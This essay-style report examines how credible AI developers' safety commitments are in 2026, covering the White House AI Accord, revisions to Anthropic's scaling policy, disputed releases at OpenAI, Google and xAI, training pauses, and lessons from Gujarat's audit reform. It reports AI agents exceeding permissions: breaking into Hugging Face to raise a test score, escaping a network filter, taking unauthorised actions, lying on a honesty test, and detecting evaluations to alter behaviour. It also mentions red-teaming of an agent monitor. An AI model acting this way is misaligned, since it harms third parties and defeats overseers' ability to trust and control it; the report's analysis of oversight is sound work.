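This design is sensible and resembles how banks and other large companies already manage risk. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a significant positive step" in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The 2023 commitments already included testing of the models by outside experts, and the Accord adds an outside check on whether the company's own controls work.

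But the text leaves most of the details to the companies. The National Law Review points out that the text contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of supervision, and doesn't name the auditors or say what would make them qualified or independent. Companies don't have to publish the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no single testing method, so the six auditors could each test something different, and nobody could use the results to compare the companies.

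The Accord also sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring works perfectly, and the monitoring shows that a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The company is supposed to fix the problem, but the Accord doesn't require it to hold back the model in the meantime. The Seoul commitments had weaker checks, but they included a promise not to deploy a model in extreme cases.

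The Accord is only a partial improvement when measured against the recommendations by Wang and colleagues. Its four layers are more specific than a promise to "empower" a safety team. But Nvidia, best known for its chips, made the same commitments as OpenAI, and the public has no guaranteed way to find out what any company did.

### The first deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members met the six companies on 3 December, and CNA reports the dates they agreed on. The last column of the table is a judgement about how easily an outsider could check each step.

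| Deadline | What the companies said they would do | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Only if the company names them |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Yes, if the announcement is public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes the standards |
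| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

These dates make the Accord more useful. The meeting "adds heft to the agreement", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). On 1 January, journalists can ask six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and any company that hasn't will have to explain why or refuse to answer. The task force has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report would be due around the beginning of February. The White House could use it to report on the companies as well.

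The wording about the board committee is weaker than the rest, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting by 31 January can miss the date without breaking its word. This caution is odd, since arranging a meeting of a few directors ought to be easier than hiring an auditor in the last four weeks of the year.

The minimum standards could also be low. Under the Accord, the companies meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they may write the rules their own auditors apply. They know more than anyone else about how their systems work, but they have a reason to choose standards they already meet.

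The deadlines will probably change some companies' practices more than others'. Anthropic's framework already included commitments to third-party audits before the Accord, and the Future of Life Institute's panel had praised OpenAI's use of outside testers. Both companies could meet the December deadline largely by continuing their existing practices. The institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so having a working internal team would be a bigger change for that company.

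None of the deadlines had arrived by the latest reports in early December, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept this promise. Even if all six hire an auditor by 31 December, outsiders will need to know what the auditor is allowed to see, because a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract and then show the auditor only its written policies.

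## What happened when companies' own safety rules became costly?

A frontier developer that holds back a model can lose its lead over rivals, which is a much bigger sacrifice than paying for an auditor. Several companies' own safety frameworks called for holding back models in certain circumstances, and by early 2026 the best models were close enough to some of the thresholds for those rules to matter.

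### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained the best-known promise to delay. Version 2.2 (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. At one of the higher safety levels, for example, Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights from thieves working for a state, or pause until it could.

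Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep its existing safeguards against people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Protection against state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

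Two kinds of document partly replace the promise. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, though it says they are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If that reasoning relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

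Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The last row of the table follows from what the other three leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
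| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | Nothing about delay |

In version 3.0, a model counts as highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress into one year, measured at the 2018–2024 rate. The first two promises also depend on evidence about unreleased models, which competitors usually keep secret. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

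Anthropic has since said, in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, to make its models safer. But it could strongly consider a pause, decide against it and still have followed the policy.

### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was a version of the replacement argument. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because of a race it expected, before the promise had forced it to stop.

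The thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

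Anthropic had hoped, under its original policy, that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. The evidence was too ambiguous for that, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth than in AI safety.

Anthropic also argues that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. However, that judgement concerned RAND's highest security level, and the next security standard in Anthropic's old policy corresponded to the level below it.

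Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He thinks even the lower level would have required a pause, possibly of several years, if models had crossed the thresholds as early as the company's leaders thought they might.

Karnofsky also says the old rule distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced a pause that would have badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions.

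One of those decisions came on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. The ability to do so was a threshold in the old policy. Anthropic admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a more demanding one.

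The decision may well have been correct. But the question was hard to judge, and the employer of the people deciding it would have had to do more if they had decided the other way. The experiments on self-serving bias suggest that even sincere people judge badly in that position.

The pressure Karnofsky describes is also evidence that the old promise had some force, since people don't worry much about triggering a rule with no penalty. Removing the penalty makes it easier for staff to say that a model is dangerous, but also easier for the company to release it anyway.

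### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics' best argument against the rewrite is that Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a promise that looked binding, then withdrew it when the company saw what it would have to give up. They can make this argument without showing that Anthropic broke a rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Other companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, and legislators built on those frameworks. If Anthropic can withdraw the promise just before it has to pause, these people can infer little from it about the one situation they most wanted it to cover.

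In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like the RSP would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher).

Defenders reply that the old policy was always conditional. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the policy's escape clause applied in 2023 only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, in 2024, it applied if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that its promise was binding.

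Critics can also cite the escape clause. To use it, Anthropic would have had to identify such a rival, and it had said it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. It avoided both steps by rewriting the policy. Karnofsky replies that using the clause would probably have alarmed nobody, because the evidence of danger would still have been unclear, and that it would have taught other developers they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy openly beforehand.

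The best defence of the rewrite is that nobody in 2023 could have known which safeguards would suit models several generations away. A rigid rule can lead a company to work on the wrong protection. Karnofsky worries, for instance, that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from ordinary security improvements that would guard against many more threats. He also denies that the company can revise its policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

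Williams and Freund at first disliked the loss of the pause promise but later came to view it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they expect that admitting to a serious danger in a Risk Report would attract much less attention than pausing would. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

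This is a good argument for the new policy, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the old one. Anthropic only has to publish a change by the day it takes effect, and version 3.0 took effect the day Anthropic announced it. A legislature that had put off a law because of the pause promise would have had no time to respond. A promise that its author can amend may still be a commitment, but it is only as strong as the obstacles to amending it. Here, those were a year of internal work, the board's approval and the loss of some people's trust.

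Anthropic amended the policy four more times by 8 July. Some changes made it stronger. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Another change reduced the number of employees who see the complete reports. Anthropic had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 people.

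Anthropic has met some of its non-binding goals. One was to build a method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished in October, almost three months early. That is encouraging, although Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach and judged its own success.

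### Three disputes at other companies

Anthropic changed its rule before a model crossed the highest thresholds. The Midas Project accuses three other developers of releasing models that their existing rules should have stopped or delayed. The group campaigns for stricter AI safety policies and publishes a list of what it considers violations. Gallagher wrote up the cases for the group and is also the source for what the companies' documents contained and how the companies replied.

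OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company classified as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher argues that this classification required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model would pursue goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI mentioned "activating associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

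OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

Even on OpenAI's reading, if a safeguard is required only once a model has an ability that the company can't reliably measure, the company can keep releasing models without ever finding that it needs the safeguard. A cautious developer would assume that the model had the ability until a test showed otherwise. OpenAI could fairly say that it disclosed the problem in its own report, though the disclosure doesn't appear until page 29.

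The charge against Google is weaker. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of the Deep Think update, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's additional evaluations had confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

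That inference is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. The case doesn't depend on it either, because the rule as Gallagher quotes it concerns an increase in performance, whichever model produced it. If Google did carry out the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but the public had no way to check, and the spokesperson's first answer suggested that no new evaluations were needed.

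xAI's case involves a number, which leaves less room for argument. In August 2025, six months after the deadline agreed in Seoul, the company replaced a draft framework that had consisted largely of placeholders. The new one barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own earlier answers when a prompt gives them a reason to. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent.

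xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, because such models often act on their own, and a false report about what they have done could hide a serious problem. There may be good reasons to exempt some specialised models, but a company that wants an exemption can write it into the rule before the release. xAI had finished the rule only a week earlier.

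The limit also allowed a model to lie on nearly half of the test and still pass. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent.

In all three cases, the company that wanted to release the model also interpreted its own rule, and it chose the reading that allowed the release. The stakes were probably modest, since Gallagher doesn't claim that any of the three models caused serious harm. But a company would have much more to gain from a favorable reading if a rule threatened to stop its most important product for months.

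### The safeguards of May 2025

The best evidence that a safety framework can change a company's behaviour comes from the old version of Anthropic's policy. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the stricter safeguards the policy required, known as ASL-3. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

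No incident had forced Anthropic to do this. Karnofsky believes that the company wouldn't have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get the companies that resell its models to use the classifiers too. Those teams had other work to do, and a public rule made it harder to put off the work on classifiers.

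This is unusually direct evidence that the policy led Anthropic to do something it would not otherwise have done, though it comes from people who helped to write or run the policy. Anthropic also points out that some other developers have since adopted similar classifiers. They may have followed its example, or faced the same risk and reached the same solution. If they would have adopted classifiers without Anthropic's example, Anthropic might also have adopted them without its policy, but later.

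Anthropic describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, so adopting them doesn't show how much it would sacrifice. In the same month, it made the security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the weights. Anthropic argued that too few people could do this to affect the risk much, and that a jailbreak could give dangerous advice to far more people. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in accepting it because it had to meet the standard that month.

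In a smaller example from 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished some evaluations three days later than its policy allowed. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Few companies would have reported a three-day delay, and this openness makes Anthropic's other claims about compliance easier to believe.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

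Companies stopped more expensive work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

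The Hugging Face attack clearly caused OpenAI to pause some work on its unreleased model Astra, but an earlier commitment may have shaped the company's response. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had defined that level long before Astra existed, so staff didn't have to invent a standard during the crisis. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have applied the standard so strictly without the attack.

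Anthropic paused some of its training too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. In its own post of 31 August, Anthropic described a narrower measure, saying it had paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. It said it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Neither of the situations in which the RSP still requires a delay had prompted the pause.

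OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On either account, the company paused in response to an incident. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI.

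The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like an if-then commitment at work. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, said OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. But the reports don't mention a rule set in advance that required OpenAI to hold the model back. The decision also became public only eight days after the September escape, when releasing a model that overstepped its permissions would have been especially hard to defend.

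Staff were also pressing for restraint. Some OpenAI researchers had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming growth in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Axios reports. Employees have a much stronger argument when they can point to an actual break-in and not just a forecast.

These pauses count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for frontier developers to stop. It probably helped that the two companies paused at around the same time, because each lost less ground to the other. But the delays lasted only weeks, and they came after models had broken into other organisations' systems. An if-then commitment is supposed to make a company act before the harm. Acting beforehand matters more for a biological weapon than for a break-in that the victim can repair.

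### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

The most recent delay fits neither explanation well. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (key paragraph quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also said no incident had caused it.

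The delay could use up much of Anthropic's lead over a rival. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

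Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, and one day's trading is little evidence of how shareholders would react to a year-long delay. But a chief executive who blames investors for a broken safety promise will now need better evidence that they would have objected.

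According to Amodei, Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard before training the next generation of models. Its policy required a delay only in the two situations in the table, and he didn't say that either applied, so the company doesn't appear to have been carrying out an old promise. But he had publicly called for a slower pace in September, and would have looked foolish if his own company had kept accelerating.

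He also had a political reason. In the same essay he proposes a law that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following it. A company that wants such a law can help its case by showing that companies can survive a delay, but that reason for delaying disappears if the law fails.

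The announcement weakens part of the case for version 3.0. Karnofsky objected to the old promise largely because it could have required a pause of several years while rivals carried on. Anthropic has since shown that it will accept a six-week delay on its own. In February, it could have promised something between the two, such as a fixed two-month delay whenever a model came close to a threshold. Instead, it promised no delay unless it had a clear lead or its rivals were also being careful.

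The remaining promises may soon matter more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model also involves a doubling of the pace, but it compares progress with 2018–2024 and covers AI capabilities in general. Anthropic has revised that definition twice since February because it has found the threshold hard to specify.

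In September Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both commitments were excellent but that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, because full access would expose their trade secrets. He still thinks the arrangement is useful. Until evaluators have that access, the public must rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of what the delay is achieving, and in January the company will decide for itself whether its new model is safe enough to train.

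## Can outside checks make a commitment credible?

If independent examiners can see the evidence behind Anthropic's decision in January, the public won't have to take the company's word for it. But an outside check can fail if the promise is too vague to test, or if the company hires a checker that needs its business and shows it only reassuring documents.

### Turning a vague pledge into a checkable one

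A useful check needs a precise claim, a standard for judging whether the company has met it, access to the evidence, and a checker who doesn't depend on the company. The 2023 White House commitments provided little of this. For example, companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs required it. A company could give 500 people access and still keep that promise, as long as it decided that all 500 jobs required it. A checkable version might read:

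> From 1 March 2027, no more than 40 named employees will be able to copy the weights of an unreleased frontier model. The company will log every attempt to access the weights. Twice a year, a security firm chosen by a government agency will compare the logs with the list of names and try to copy the weights from an ordinary employee's account. Within 30 days, the firm will publish the number of people with access, the number of attempts the company couldn't explain, and whether its own attempt succeeded. The company breaks this commitment if more than 40 people have access, if any attempt remains unexplained, or if the firm obtains the weights.

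The numbers are only illustrations. The published results would show anyone whether the company had kept its word, without revealing how its defences work. If the firm copied the weights, the company would have up to 30 days to fix the weakness before thieves could read about it.

This more precise promise is also riskier to make. If the outside firm finds 46 people with access, the company can't defend itself by saying that all 46 needed it. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, and a government that wants the precise version will probably have to insist on it.

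Even a perfect check doesn't make a company answer for what the checker finds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, make it justify itself to a competent body, and impose consequences if it has done badly. An audit mostly provides the information needed for the first of these.

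### When factories choose their own auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied how well the audits worked and then tested a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

The original rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and the regulator to recertify them every two years. A firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing an inaccurate report. But each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the price. Plants paid an average of about $480, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Auditors and plant owners said a report could cost as little as $200. At those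 prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent of readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. An auditor inventing a number would have good reason to choose one in that range, since it would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

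Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues then changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- The engineers rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
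- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to give a false pass. Some firms audited plants under both the old and new rules in the same year, and they reported violations more often under the new rules, where neither the firm nor the plant had chosen the other. The improvement therefore wasn't just the result of more honest firms taking the work.

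About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

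The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think these were genuine, but when they capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution, taken alone, was too small to distinguish from chance.

Duflo and colleagues also couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't assigned it at random. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39 percent of their particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 percent of readings in that range.

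Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. An industry can therefore pay for its own audits, provided companies can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

### Could AI audits work the same way?

AI developers' arrangements are closer to Gujarat's old system. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, as Reuters notes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the White House Accord leaves its signatories to find their own auditors by 31 December. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company with a strict auditor can look for a more lenient one.

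An AI version of the reform could have every frontier developer pay into a common fund. An outside body would assign the evaluators and set their fees, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. Suppose an evaluator goes easy on a company in ten tests. The chance that the second team repeats at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so assigning one at random might mean choosing among only three or four. The results are also harder to compare, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. A bonus for accuracy would therefore make sense only for tests that another team can closely repeat, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

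Surprise inspections may also help less with AI. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, which is one reason to send engineers unannounced. An evaluator can keep a test secret from an AI company, but the model may still recognise it. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem.

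Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that fixing the fee may not remove every bias. Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months will learn much more, but they may also start to take the company's side.

### Who checks AI developers now

METR, the non-profit that measured Anthropic's pace of progress, does much of the outside evaluation of frontier developers, though it didn't set out to be an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements, and says nobody should regard either model as audited.

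METR now reviews parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. For a pilot review, METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A later review covered the case Anthropic made in its February 2026 report about the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated AI research. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. For example, they thought a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

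METR (2026) published this review in two versions, one of the original report and one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers can see what the outside criticism changed. But a critical review doesn't oblige Anthropic to hold back a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to order an external review, but according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it didn't request one for the August report. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, in October and November.

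These reviews don't follow the same schedule as model releases. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks that drew on non-public information. A review that arrives after people have started using a model can improve the next decision, but it is too late to affect that model's release.

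METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. So it needs access from developers more than their money. That is better than depending on them for fees, but a company that disliked a review could still decline to invite METR back.

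Anthropic began to fulfil its promise of embedded evaluators on 15 October 2026. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

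This is much better than an ordinary non-disclosure agreement. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a source said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the narrower task of reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

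Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The arrangement also differs from bank supervision in that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator.

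OpenAI, which made the same promise in September, has given outsiders access for a narrower project. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found some. These results are good evidence that outside checks are worth having, because both companies already had staff responsible for those systems.

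The table compares the main arrangements with Gujarat's current one.

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | What does the checker see? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, now with the trust's approval | METR's funders | The report and some internal evidence | METR's review |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR's findings, with limited redactions |
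| The test of OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | The monitoring system | A report on the test |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government, but developers decide on access | Taxpayers | Models before release | Some results |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price | The plant and its emissions | The report goes to the regulator |

Government institutes have no client to please, but they lose some of that advantage if developers decide how much to show them. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has met some of the private groups that may carry out audits. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted many of these groups because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour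 slowing AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

Evaluators' own leanings matter, which is another reason to have a second team repeat some of the tests. A recheck can expose an evaluator who is too harsh as easily as one who is too lenient.

Other organisations are trying to make audits more systematic. Gallagher reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is starting to build the infrastructure for verifying companies' claims. METR's staff helped to write AEF-1, a standard that covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

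States have also turned to audits, through Illinois's audit law (SB 315) and California's measure for a registry of auditors (AB 1405). Before the experiment, Gujarat already required companies to commission audits and had a system for certifying auditors, yet the false reports continued. A registry lets officials remove dishonest auditors, but only after someone catches them. Gujarat's experience suggests that a law requiring audits would leave the main conflict of interest in place if it let the company choose the auditor and negotiate the fee.

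In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require frontier developers to use external evaluators and disclose results, risks and incidents. This would stop a company from refusing all outside scrutiny, but it would do less to stop one from choosing lenient evaluators unless the government also controlled the choice.

### Who writes the standard?

An honest auditor with full access may still prove little if the standard is weak. Gallagher's example is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic chose this document, instead of its more detailed RSP, as the framework the law obliges it to follow. Gallagher says the document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied, but the public would learn very little from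 that finding.

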